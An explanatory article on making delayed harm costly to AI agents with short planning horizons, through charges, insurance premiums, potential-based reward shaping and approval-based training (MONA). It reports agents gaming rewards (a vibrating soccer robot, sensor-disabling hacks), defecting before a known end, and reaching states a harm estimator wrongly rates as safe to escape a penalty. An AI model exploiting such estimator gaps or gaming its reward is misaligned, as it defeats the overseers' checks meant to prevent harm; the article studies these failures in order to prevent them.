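# Making future harm costly now to AI agents that plan only a short way ahead

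## Why harm after the planning horizon does not count, and what could make it count

An AI agent is a program that picks actions to score well on an objective, which usually covers only a limited period of the future. A recommender system may be scored on the next click, and a trading program on the day's profit. Damage after that period does not lower the score, so an agent that maximises its score will accept any amount of such damage for a small gain now.

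The same problem arose long before AI agents, with firms that could close before they had to pay for the damage they caused and employees who would have left by then. The remedies people tried, and those machine-learning researchers have proposed since, impose a penalty for the later damage at the time of the choice. Some change the reward an agent is trained on. Others require money, such as a bond before the work starts or an insurance premium. Whether any of them changes what the agent does depends on simple arithmetic.

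### Planning horizon, discounting and delayed harm

An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards it counts when it chooses an action. In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them, the usual objective includes this horizon explicitly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the objective as the expected sum of the rewards from step 0 to step H − 1, where H is the horizon and each reward depends on the state of the world, the action and the state that follows. The sum leaves out any reward at step H or later, however large. Delayed harm is damage that an action causes but that arrives after the horizon, so the sum leaves it out too.

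Discounting is a softer way of neglecting the future than a cutoff at the planning horizon. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) combines both in one formula, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ and stops the sum at some last step. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. At γ = 1 every step in the sum has the same weight, while at γ = 0.5 a reward loses half its weight with each step of delay. A sum without a last step generally needs a γ below 1, because otherwise the total may have no definite value.

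"Time horizon" has another meaning in discussions of AI progress. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses it for the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably. That number measures the model's ability and doesn't show which rewards the model counts. The same model can have a short planning horizon in one job and a long one in another.

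Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, changed how far ahead agents planned using only the prompt. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro, a large language model (LLM), and played games about sharing a resource or setting production. When told to maximize profit in the current round and ignore later ones, they chose the best immediate response and settled at the Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own move. When told to maximize their total over many rounds, they explored cautiously and changed their moves very slowly. When not told the number of rounds, they wavered between these two approaches and play became unstable.

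### A choice between 10 and 6

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions at step 0. The harmful action gives an immediate reward of 10, and the harmless one gives 6. The harmful action also causes damage of 100 at step 10. The agent's planning horizon is 3 steps, so it counts only what happens at steps 0, 1 and 2.

Suppose also that the reward function correctly assigns −100 to the damage at step 10. The agent still compares 10 with 6 and takes the harmful action, because it would need a horizon of at least 11 steps to count the damage. If it counted the damage, it would compare −90 with 6.

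A discounting agent with no cut-off still gives the late damage some weight. At γ = 0.9 the damage weighs about 35, far more than the gain of 4 from the harmful action, so the agent holds back. At γ = 0.5 it weighs 100/1,024, or roughly 0.1, and the agent goes ahead. The break-even γ is about 0.725. Damage above 4,096 would deter even the agent with γ = 0.5, but no amount of damage at that late date would deter the agent that counts only three steps. To deter that agent, the penalty has to come within those three steps.

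### The deterrence condition

An in-horizon charge is any penalty, price or lost reward that reaches the agent before its planning horizon ends. In the example it has to arrive by step 2. Nobody at that point can usually say with certainty what the agent did or what will come of it, so the charge will miss some harmful actions and hit some harmless ones. Let C be its size, p the chance that it falls on an agent that took the harmful action, and q the chance that it falls on one that took the harmless action. The harmful action is then worth 10 − pC on average and the harmless one 6 − qC. The agent prefers the harmless action when

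(p − q) × C > 4.

To deter harm, the charge multiplied by the difference between the chances of being charged for a harmful action and for a harmless one must exceed the gain from doing harm. Suppose the harmful action is worth 10 to the agent before any charge and the harmless one is worth 6, and an inspector charges the agent for half of its harmful actions and, wrongly, for a tenth of its harmless ones. The difference between the chances is 0.4 and the gain from harm is 4, so the charge must exceed 10. At a charge of 12, the harmful action is worth 4 on average and the harmless one 4.8, so the agent switches to the harmless one.

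The condition depends on the difference between p and q, so catching more harmful actions does not always make an inspector more effective. An inspector who charges 90% of the harmful actions and 80% of the harmless ones catches more harmful actions than the first inspector, but the charge now has to exceed 40. If the two chances are equal, no charge works, because the agent pays the same on average whichever action it takes. Wrongful charges also set an upper limit on the charge. If the agent can also do nothing, for a payoff of 0, the first inspector's charge steers it towards the harmless action only between 10 and 60. Above 60, the agent does best to do nothing.

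Delay inside the horizon also matters if the agent discounts the future. If it halves value at each step, a charge at step 2 counts for a quarter of its face value, so the threshold rises from 10 to 40. The C in the formula includes only what the agent can lose, so a judgment-proof agent, one that cannot pay for the harm it causes, may not be deterred even by a well-targeted charge.

The condition gives the smallest charge that changes this choice, but it doesn't determine how large the charge ought to be. Economists usually recommend a charge equal to the expected harm, which may be much larger or smaller than this minimum.

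### A deposit that fails and a premium that works

One proposal is to take the full 100 from the agent at the start and return it at step 10 if no damage has appeared. The deposit equals the harm, and somebody else already holds it, so it can cover the harm even if the agent has no money left by then.

However, the deposit does not change the agent's choice, because the agent pays it at step 0 whichever action it takes, and the refund is as far beyond the planning horizon as the damage. The table shows the payoffs the agent counts over its three steps.

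| Arrangement | Harmful action | Harmless action | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 6 | harmful |
| Deposit of 100 for either action, refund at step 10 | −90 | −94 | harmful |
| Deposit of 100 for the harmful action only | −90 | 6 | harmless |
| Premium of 5 for the harmful action only | 5 | 6 | harmless |

An agent that has no cut-off but halves value at each step does count the refund, valuing it at about 0.1, so the deposit narrows the gap in value between the two actions from 4 to 3.9. If the agent could also do nothing and keep its 100, the deposit would discourage it from working at all but would still not move it from one kind of work to the other.

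A deposit required only for the harmful action does deter the agent, but only as an ordinary immediate cost; the refund plays no part. It also requires someone who can tell the two actions apart at step 0. A refundable deposit that fails to prevent harm can still lead the agent to repair it later. Most agents replan as they go, so at step 8 an agent with a three-step horizon takes the refund at step 10 into account. If repair is still possible then, the agent will spend up to 100 on it to get the deposit back.

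A premium is what an underwriter charges for promising to cover a loss. Suppose an underwriter is liable for the 100 at step 10, and charges the agent 5 today to cover the harmful action and nothing to cover the harmless one. The harmful action now yields 5 and the harmless one 6, so the agent chooses the harmless one. The premium changes the agent's choice even though it is one-twentieth the size of the deposit, which did not.

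A premium of 5 covers the average payout if the damage of 100 follows one time in twenty. An underwriter certain to pay out 100 would charge much more. To deter the agent, the premium on the harmful action only has to exceed the premium on the other action by more than 4. A flat premium of 5 on both would leave the gap of 4 between them unchanged.

A deposit works only if the agent looks ahead to step 10, which this agent does not do. With a premium, a long-horizon party looks ahead instead. This is a person, firm or model that will still care about the harm, or answer for it, when it happens, and that can charge the agent for it now. An insurer could be one. In a training run, an engineer can fill the same role by writing a potential function, which gives each state a number for the harm still to come. Without such a party, the damage at step 10 does not affect the agent's choice at step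 0. The party's own horizon must also extend to the harm, because an underwriter that expects to be out of business by step 10 has no more reason than the agent to account for the damage.

### Where a charge can act

A charge has to reach whatever does the choosing, and with AI agents that is less simple than it is with people.

A developer can build the penalty into the training reward. Training then makes the penalised action rarer, even if the finished agent has no information about the penalty. In this case, p and q are the rates at which training penalised the two actions, and the planning horizon is the one used in the training objective. The agent can keep avoiding the action in settings where nothing is penalised. However, this method does not discourage forms of harm that training never penalised.

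Alternatively, someone can tell a deployed agent about the charge in its instructions or in a contract. This leaves the model unchanged, as the two Gemini Pro prompts did. It works only if the agent reads the terms, believes them and reasons from them when choosing an action. Deterrence then depends on how likely the agent thinks the charge is, so a charge that applies to half of all harmful actions deters nothing if the agent thinks it applies to none.

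A court or an insurer will more often send the bill to the agent's owner. Paying it doesn't change the agent's reward or instructions, so the agent still compares 10 with 6. The charge has an effect only if the owner reacts by retraining the agent, rewriting its instructions, blocking the action or switching the agent off. Charging the owner can be worthwhile because the owner may have a much longer horizon than the agent, so a bill at step 20 may still influence the owner even though it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

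### Retaliation and the last round

Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can penalize cheating without an underwriter. If one of them cheats, the others can refuse to cooperate with it afterwards. If they refuse promptly, the loss of cooperation falls within the cheater's planning horizon.

The threat of retaliation stops deterring defection when everybody knows which round is the last. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023), in *AI4GCC*, set out the argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. In their example, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, and a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect. Since nothing in the second-to-last round can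 change that result, that round is in effect a last round as well, and both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest making the length of the game random as a remedy. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Under their payoffs, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 3 in every later round. For cooperation to be at least as good as defection, the probability d that the game continues after each round needs to be only 1/4.

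A short planning horizon differs from a known last round because it moves forward each time the agent plans again. Suppose an agent counts payoffs over three rounds, plans afresh in each, and faces a partner who punishes any defection from the next round onwards. Defecting at once brings 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while cooperating twice and defecting in the third round brings 13. The agent therefore cooperates now and plans to defect in the third round, but when it plans again, it postpones the defection by another round. Prompt retaliation can keep such an agent cooperating indefinitely, provided that no fixed last round comes within its planning horizon.

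In experiments from 2026, language-model agents took the end of the game into account when choosing how to act. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game with nine agents. In each round, a donor can pay 1 to give another agent 5. The two then swap roles for the next round with new partners, and no pair meets twice. A recipient cannot repay its donor directly, but it can post a public message about the donor, which the paper calls gossip. When the game has a known end, the only equilibrium that survives backward induction is to refuse in every round. When the game has no end and gossip is possible, cooperation can hold as long as the discount factor is at least 1/5, the cost divided by the benefit. The experiments set the discount factor at 0.99.

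The researchers ran each condition five times, with 36 rounds per run, so the conditions differed in what the prompt said about the ending. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors gave when gossip was available.

| Model | Prompt states a fixed end | Prompt states no end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
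| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96% | 99% |

The paper classes the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. When the prompt gave a fixed end, the reasoning models refused to donate from the beginning, as backward induction prescribes. They also never donated in the endless game when Zhu and colleagues removed gossip. If nobody reports what a donor does, it is treated the same whether it gives or refuses, so p equals q in the deterrence condition and the threat does not deter it.

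With only five runs per condition, some of these figures are imprecise (the 69% has a standard error of 24 points), and the prompts told the agents to care only about their own payoff. Still, the difference between 0–2% and 69–100% is too large for noise to explain, and a second game with five agents and 10 rounds showed a similar difference. GPT-4o Mini's 96% raises a separate problem, because the model kept giving even when the stated payoffs made giving a losing choice. That helps the other players in this game, but it gives no assurance that the model would respond to a stated charge.

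Yao and colleagues saw cooperation break down later and more gradually. Two Gemini Pro agents set production quantities in a market where more output lowers the price for both. The selfish equilibrium is 5 units each, and the best joint outcome is 3.75 each, which the agents reached in round 5. Retaliation worked while rounds remained. When the researchers forced one player up to 5.625, the other raised its own output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first player cut back. One agent moved to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round one agent produced 5.25, the exact selfish reply to an opponent producing 4.5.

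From these moves the researchers calculated how much weight an agent put on the other's profit, and the weight fell from 1 to 0.6 to 0. They model the weight as shrinking in proportion to the number of rounds left, but this fits poorly because it was still 1 about halfway through. The paper shows the pattern in a single run and doesn't report how many runs there were, so it is better evidence that the weight can collapse this way than of how often it does.

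The fishery experiment in Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, comes closest to a true case of delayed harm. Five agents harvest from a common stock that regrows, with a capacity of 100 units, and the stock collapses if it drops below 5. Yuan and colleagues extended the game from its usual 12 rounds to 120. Agents that used the paper's reasoning method kept the stock at capacity for most of the game and then exhausted it in the final rounds. Agents using two rival methods lost their fish earlier because they coordinated poorly. Yuan and colleagues call the final exhaustion optimal, because saving the stock has no remaining value once the end is known and near. That is correct within the game because the game assigns no value to fish in round 121. Anyone who hoped to fish then would need a party with a long horizon to charge the agents for the last harvest.

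### Why a longer horizon is not a general cure

Lengthening the planning horizon prevents the harm in the example, but it does not work for every kind of harm. When the agent in the example plans 11 steps ahead instead of 3, it declines the harmful action without needing a penalty. But Carroll and colleagues study the influence that AI systems exert on what people want, and find that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to exert it.

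In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a longer horizon does help. Clickbait increases a recommender system's engagement immediately but erodes the user's trust later. A system with a one-step horizon always shows clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost engagement and stops. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

In another example, a longer horizon encourages harm instead. A system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that he does not want to see. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards, so a system that counts only one step does not show him the theories, but one that counts three or more does. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple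 cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If the system can get a higher long-run average score after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worth causing.

A longer horizon therefore lets a system find plans that need many steps, gives slow efforts to gain influence time to succeed, and includes later bad consequences that a short horizon leaves out. Which effect is strongest depends on the case. For example, the same extension can stop the clickbait and also start the system working on Bob.

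The last effect, the useful one, also requires that the reward eventually reflect the damage. In the example with 10 and 6 it did, by assumption, at step 10. In Bob's case, the reward never reflects the damage, because the system uses his current ratings at each step and he approves by the second step. Extending the horizon only adds more of his approval to the sum. A penalty for converting him would have to come from somebody who judges the conversion by standards other than the ratings it produces.

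## Reward shaping with an estimate of future harm

An engineer who can estimate how much harm an agent's actions will cause later can add that estimate to the agent's reward as a penalty during training. Researchers call this kind of addition reward shaping, and they use it mostly to speed up learning in tasks where the real reward is so rare that an agent seldom finds it by chance.

Careless shaping changes what the agent learns to do. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe two cases from the late 1990s. A soccer robot that earned a bonus for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding robot that earned a bonus for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles, collecting the bonus without reaching the goal.

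The best-known remedy penalizes the agent for moving away from the goal as well as rewarding it for moving closer. This provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is useful for speeding up learning but an obstacle to deterring harm, because the behaviour that scores best over a short planning horizon may be the harmful one.

### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

The proof goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. They use a potential function, written Φ. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

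F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, a policy being a rule that picks an action in each state. This holds for any potential function, even an inaccurate one. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other form of extra reward is safe in general, since it may make a worse policy score best unless one knows more about the task.

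To deter harm, the engineer sets each state's potential to the negative of the harm still to come. A state with no harm on the way has a potential of 0, and one with damage of 100 on the way has a potential of −100. With γ = 1, moving from the first state to the second immediately reduces the agent's reward by 100, even if the damage is still many steps off.

To see why the best policy survives, add up the extra rewards over three steps, from state s₀ to s₃:

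(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give the same derivation for any number of steps H. The total is

γᴴ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

This is a telescoping sum. The potential of the first state does not affect the agent's choice, because the agent starts there whatever it does next. The other term shrinks towards zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

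### The term left over when an episode ends

Most training breaks experience into episodes of limited length, where the potential of the final state does not vanish. That potential depends on where the agent's actions have led, so the extra rewards can change which policy is best.

Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, restored the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(first state) for every sequence of actions. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the correction works because each step's extra reward subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No later step can subtract potential added at the last step, so the last step must not add any.

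The correction removes the deterrent from the example with 10 and 6 when γ = 1, the horizon is three steps, and the potential is −100 in every state between the harmful action and the damage at step 10.

| Action and rule | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, last potential kept | 10 − 100 | 0 | 0 | −90 |
| Harmful, last potential set to zero | 10 − 100 | 0 | +100 | 10 |
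| Harmless, either rule | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the engineer keeps the last potential, the agent compares −90 with 6 and chooses the harmless action. If the engineer sets it to zero, the agent receives a reward of 100 at step 2 for moving from a state with potential −100 to one whose potential counts as 0. This reward cancels the penalty at step 0 because both fall within the planning horizon, so the agent compares 10 with 6 again and chooses the harmful action.

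Grzes's correction preserves the best policy of the original three-step task, as intended. The harmful action is best in that task, so no method that provably preserves the best policy can deter this agent. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that potential-based methods preserve the best policy by making the total extra reward independent of what the agent does. To deter the agent, that total would have to differ between the two actions.

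Their own method does let the total depend on the agent's actions, but it adjusts the extra reward whenever that reward would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. It judges actions by the original reward, so it would also remove the penalty for harm. They compare it with an older method that shrinks the extra reward to zero before training ends. Under the older method, the agent would be back to comparing 10 with 6 for the last part of its training.

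Under the zero rule, the charge can still affect an agent early in training. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* that, given the same experience, a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The −100 therefore acts only as an initial estimate of the dangerous state's value. Each episode that passes through that state and ends without damage moves the estimate closer to zero. An agent that rarely tries the harmful action may keep avoiding it for a long time, and an engineer could mistake this lack of exploration for a working deterrent.

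### Keeping the last potential on purpose

A designer who wants deterrence has to keep the last potential and give up the guarantee. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, kept it for a different reason. In their tasks, the agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. Under the zero rule, all episodes that miss the goal get the same total, so the agent cannot tell from the total whether it came close. Keeping the last potential gives a higher total to episodes that end nearer the goal.

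Cipollone and colleagues still wanted the best policy for the original task, so they trained two learners on the same experience. One learned from the shaped reward and chose the actions. The other learned from the original reward and produced the final policy. Preventing harm with this method requires deploying the learner trained on the shaped reward, because the other learns to choose the harmful action.

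Researchers also disagree about which episode endings require setting the potential to zero. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero even when a fixed time limit cuts the episode short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar do so only when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, and compute the potential as usual at the time limit. The choice makes little difference in their experiments because, with 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential. In a three-step episode with the same γ, it could reach 97%.

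Under their convention, the agent choosing between 10 and 6 could still avoid the penalty of 100. The penalty stands if time runs out, but if the agent can end the episode itself within its three steps, perhaps by declaring the task finished, it gets the 100 back and scores 10. To deter this agent, the engineer has to keep the potential in place however the episode ends.

Keeping the last potential does not count the damage twice when it falls within the horizon. Suppose the horizon is 12 steps and the reward includes −100 for damage at step 10. Shaping subtracts 100 at step 0, when the potential drops. At step 10, the reward subtracts 100 for the damage, and shaping adds 100 back as the potential returns to zero because no harm is left to come. The total is again −90. With γ = 1 and an accurate potential, the harmful action scores −90 at every horizon of one step or more.

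Discounting weakens the penalty. With a potential of −100, a horizon of three steps and γ = 0.9, the leftover term is −72.9. At γ = 0.5 it is −12.5, which still deters the agent because the harmful action then scores −2.5. This works only if the engineer leaves the potential undiscounted. If the potential discounted the damage at the agent's own rate of 0.5 per step, the penalty would be only about 0.1, which is how much the damage would count for an agent with the same discount factor and no cut-off.

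If the damage never appears in the reward, perhaps because it falls on someone else, the potential stays at −100 and the penalty shrinks as episodes get longer. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is larger than the gain of 4 for horizons of up to 30 steps, and smaller for horizons of 31 steps or more.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, treat the leftover term as a bias and calculate how long an episode must be for the original best policy to survive it. For rewards between 0 and R and potentials between 0 and M, a sufficient condition is

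H > log(D / (M + R/(1 − γ))) / log γ,

where D is the difference in value between the best policy and the second best. Adding 100 to every potential in the example puts them in the required range without changing the comparison. With D = 4, M = 100, R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the condition guarantees the original best policy from 38 steps. To a designer who wants deterrence, that is a warning, because from that length on the harmful action is certain to be the best one again.

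### Planning with a terminal value

The kept potential plays the same role as the terminal value in planning. A planner that searches only n steps ahead can score each plan by adding the rewards from those steps to the estimated value of everything that follows from the plan's final state. The shaped total differs from this score only by the potential of the first state, which is the same for every plan.

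Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a planner of this kind for simulated robots. Before each move, a simulation checks whether a backup controller could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. If it could not, the planner replaces the move with a safe one. Of the safe plans, it chooses the one with the highest

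r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is an estimate, learned by the robot's neural network, of the total reward from that point on.

In one of their illustrations, a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. A puddle on the right would lower its reward, but lies beyond the planning horizon. The rewards within that horizon are about equal on both sides. The robot goes left because the terminal value, an estimate of later reward, is lower on the right, so a small delayed harm affects its choice.

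If the estimate is exact, the planner needs to look only one step ahead. In the running example it compares 10 − 100 with 6 + 0, and gets the ranking that an agent with a horizon of 11 steps would get. For an inexact estimate, Banerjee and colleagues prove that choosing the planner's action loses at most

2Bγⁿ + ε

compared with the best action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. B is the largest error of the estimate in any state the agent can reach in n steps, and ε is the loss from imperfect search. The factor of 2 is there because the estimate may rate the best plan too low by B and a worse plan too high by B. If B and ε are both zero, the loss is zero at every horizon.

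The running example shows that this bound can be tight. The harmful action loses 96, the difference between 6 and −90. With γ = 1 and perfect search, the bound rules out the harmful action only if B is below 48. At an error of exactly 48, the estimates could be −52 for the harmful state and −48 for the harmless one, and both actions would then total −42.

Banerjee and colleagues compared planning horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps in their hardest task, where a robot that controls its own acceleration has to reach a goal inside two rotating walls, each with a small opening. The robot did much better with five steps than with one, earning higher reward and needing fewer corrections by the safety check. With nine steps it reached good performance sooner than with five, but both ended at the same level.

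The failure at one step doesn't contradict the theory, because the estimate was far from exact. Early in training, some robots got through the walls and then wandered about because their network had not yet learned how good it was to be near the goal. A longer search makes up for some of this, but Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of simulated moves the planner needed to explore each horizon properly grew roughly exponentially with the horizon's length.

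The experiment measures how well a terminal value guides a robot to its goal, and provides little evidence about deterrence. The safety check, a hard constraint, kept the robots from colliding regardless of the estimate. It also relied on a perfect, deterministic model of the surroundings, which an engineer estimating harm far in the future rarely has.

### Errors that matter and errors that do not

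With a three-step horizon and γ = 1, the agent chooses the harmless action when the potential at the end of the harmful path is more than 4 below the potential at the end of the harmless one. This can hold even when the estimate of harm is far off. If the engineer estimates the harm at 5 instead of 100, the harmful action scores 5, which is still less than the harmless one. The two actions tie only when the estimate is 25 times too small. Overestimating the harm of both paths by the same amount doesn't change the agent's choice either.

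An error that narrows the gap between the two paths is worse, even when both estimates are very negative. If the estimator rates the harmful path at −100 and the harmless one at −97, the agent compares totals of −90 and −91 and chooses the harmful path.

The most damaging error is rating a dangerous state as safe when the agent can reach that state in time. Suppose the agent takes the harmful action at step 0 and receives a penalty of 100. At step 1 it moves to a state where the damage is still coming but the estimator predicts none, perhaps because a sensor does not cover it. The potential rises from −100 to 0, so the agent receives a reward of 100. Its total is 10, and the damage still arrives at step 10.

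Only the potential of the last state counts, so the agent has all three steps to find such a state. It will take this route if getting there reduces its reward by less than 4. Random misses are much less serious. An estimator that misses 95% of harmful outcomes, in a way the agent cannot predict or influence, still imposes an average penalty of 5, which is enough to deter the agent. But if the estimator always misses the same state, even just one, it may not deter the agent at all, because training rewards the agent for finding that state.

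The agent regains the lost reward when the estimated harm falls, so it also has a reason to repair the damage. However, it has just as much reason to reach a state that only looks safe, and will choose whichever takes less effort. A larger penalty strengthens both incentives equally.

The engineer could penalize every fall in the potential and give no reward when it rises. This closes the route through the wrongly rated state, because the agent never gets its 100 back, but it also removes the reward for repair. It also penalizes the agent for noise in the estimate. If the estimate wavered between 0 and −3 along a harmless path, the agent would lose 3 on each drop. Two drops during ordinary work would lose it 6, more than the 4 it would gain from the harmful action.

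### Learning from a potential the agent cannot see

The engineer's estimate can use information the agent never has. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent saw only the 7×7 or 5×5 area around it. They computed the potential from the full map and used it only in training. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its goal, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward.

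They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest safe path, and to zero at the goal and in the lava. The table shows a learning score (the success rate averaged over training, from 0 to 1) and the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps. Each figure comes from ten runs.

| Potential | Score, 7×7 view | Score, 5×5 view | Lava deaths, 7×7 | Lava deaths, 5×5 |
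|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight line | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Straight line, lower beside lava | 0.47 | not tested | 56.3% | not tested |
| Shortest safe path | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential helped the agents learn, although they never saw the map used to compute it. The improvement over no shaping was barely statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499), and the evidence was stronger with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which ignores the lava, had no clear benefit.

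Early deaths rose with every potential, probably because of the zero rule. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is about −0.5. A step into the lava raises it to zero and gives the agent an extra reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode the extra rewards come to the same total whether the agent dies or arrives, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has barely begun to learn still responds to the immediate reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted the rise from the formula, but they class the death rates as exploratory.

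Of these tests, the one in the third row of the table comes closest to using a potential based on harm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential by about 0.12 on squares next to the lava, and deaths did not fall. The agent loses that amount of reward when it approaches the lava and regains it when it steps in, which is what the designer most wanted it to avoid. The penalty was small and also covered the only gap in the line, so the test doesn't show that a danger signal can never work.

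Shaping also made learning less reliable in a simpler task with a wall instead of lava. With the 5×5 view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded. Adding a constant to the potential did not solve the problem, and the cause of the loops remains unknown.

The size of the view made no detectable difference to the benefit of shaping, but shaping with a potential cannot train an agent to make distinctions it cannot observe. Suppose the harmful action causes damage of 100 only under some hidden condition. The agent then learns the average charge. If the condition holds in 3% of cases, the average is 3 and the agent takes the action every time, including when it causes damage. If it holds in 5%, the agent never takes the action, although it would usually have been harmless.

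### Who supplies the estimate

Banerjee and colleagues used the agent's own value estimates to estimate future harm, but these can reflect only harm that the training reward includes. An agent trained on three steps of rewards never receives the −100 at step 10, so its value estimate for the dangerous state stays near zero. The estimate of harm therefore has to come from a person or system that looks further ahead.

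That party could use records of earlier episodes. It would note the state at the end of step 2, check at step 10 or later what damage followed, and fit a model that predicts the damage from the state. The records must run long enough for the harm to appear and include enough harmful actions for the model to learn from. If the penalty works, new records will contain fewer of those actions, and the model will learn less about the states that matter most.

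If no such records exist, the engineer can solve a simplified model of the task and use its values as the potential. Cipollone and colleagues did this with a map that reduces a building to its rooms and the connections between them. Canonaco and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to describe a simpler version of a task than to write a good potential function.

Cipollone and colleagues found that mistakes in the simplified model did only limited damage to performance. Their second learner trained on the true reward, so it could correct a misleading potential. But when the reward leaves out the harm, nothing in training corrects a harm estimate that is too low.

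Engineers may also want to update the estimate during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, and that researchers have not settled how quickly the extra reward can change without making learning unstable. The sum still telescopes if each step subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added, so the agent's total penalty equals the latest estimate. Recalculating the old state's potential with the new estimator breaks this. If the estimate for the dangerous states rises from 5 to 100 after step 0, an agent that stays in them receives a total penalty of 100 under the first method and only 5 under the second.

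All these methods need a number for the harm in each state the agent might end up in. An overseer who approves or rejects each proposed action can judge its long-run effects without such numbers.

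## One-step training with far-sighted approval (MONA)

An overseer can penalize an agent for later harm by scoring each action as the agent takes it, with a low score for any action that looks likely to end badly. Researchers call this score approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combined it with the shortest possible planning horizon in Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). This method trains an agent on one step at a time, so no reward from a later step counts.

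A short horizon makes agents ignore delayed harm, but it also makes them ignore delayed gains, and some harmful plans earn their reward only later. Farquhar and colleagues use a one-step horizon to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks need preparation, such as disabling a sensor before doing what the sensor would have detected. An agent that doesn't count the later reward gains nothing by preparing.

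### What one-step training removes and what approval adds

Ordinary reinforcement learning counts the discounted rewards of every step to the end of the episode. MONA keeps only the immediate reward r₀ and adds the overseer's approval A of the action:

r₀ + A.

During training, the agent still plays out whole episodes. The training program then splits each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the agent as if each step were its own episode, so a reward at step 2 can no longer reinforce an action at step 0.

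In the example with rewards of 10 and 6, an overseer who foresees the damage of 100 can deter a one-step agent by lowering approval for the harmful action by 100. If the overseer doesn't foresee the damage, MONA offers no protection, because the action's reward comes immediately.

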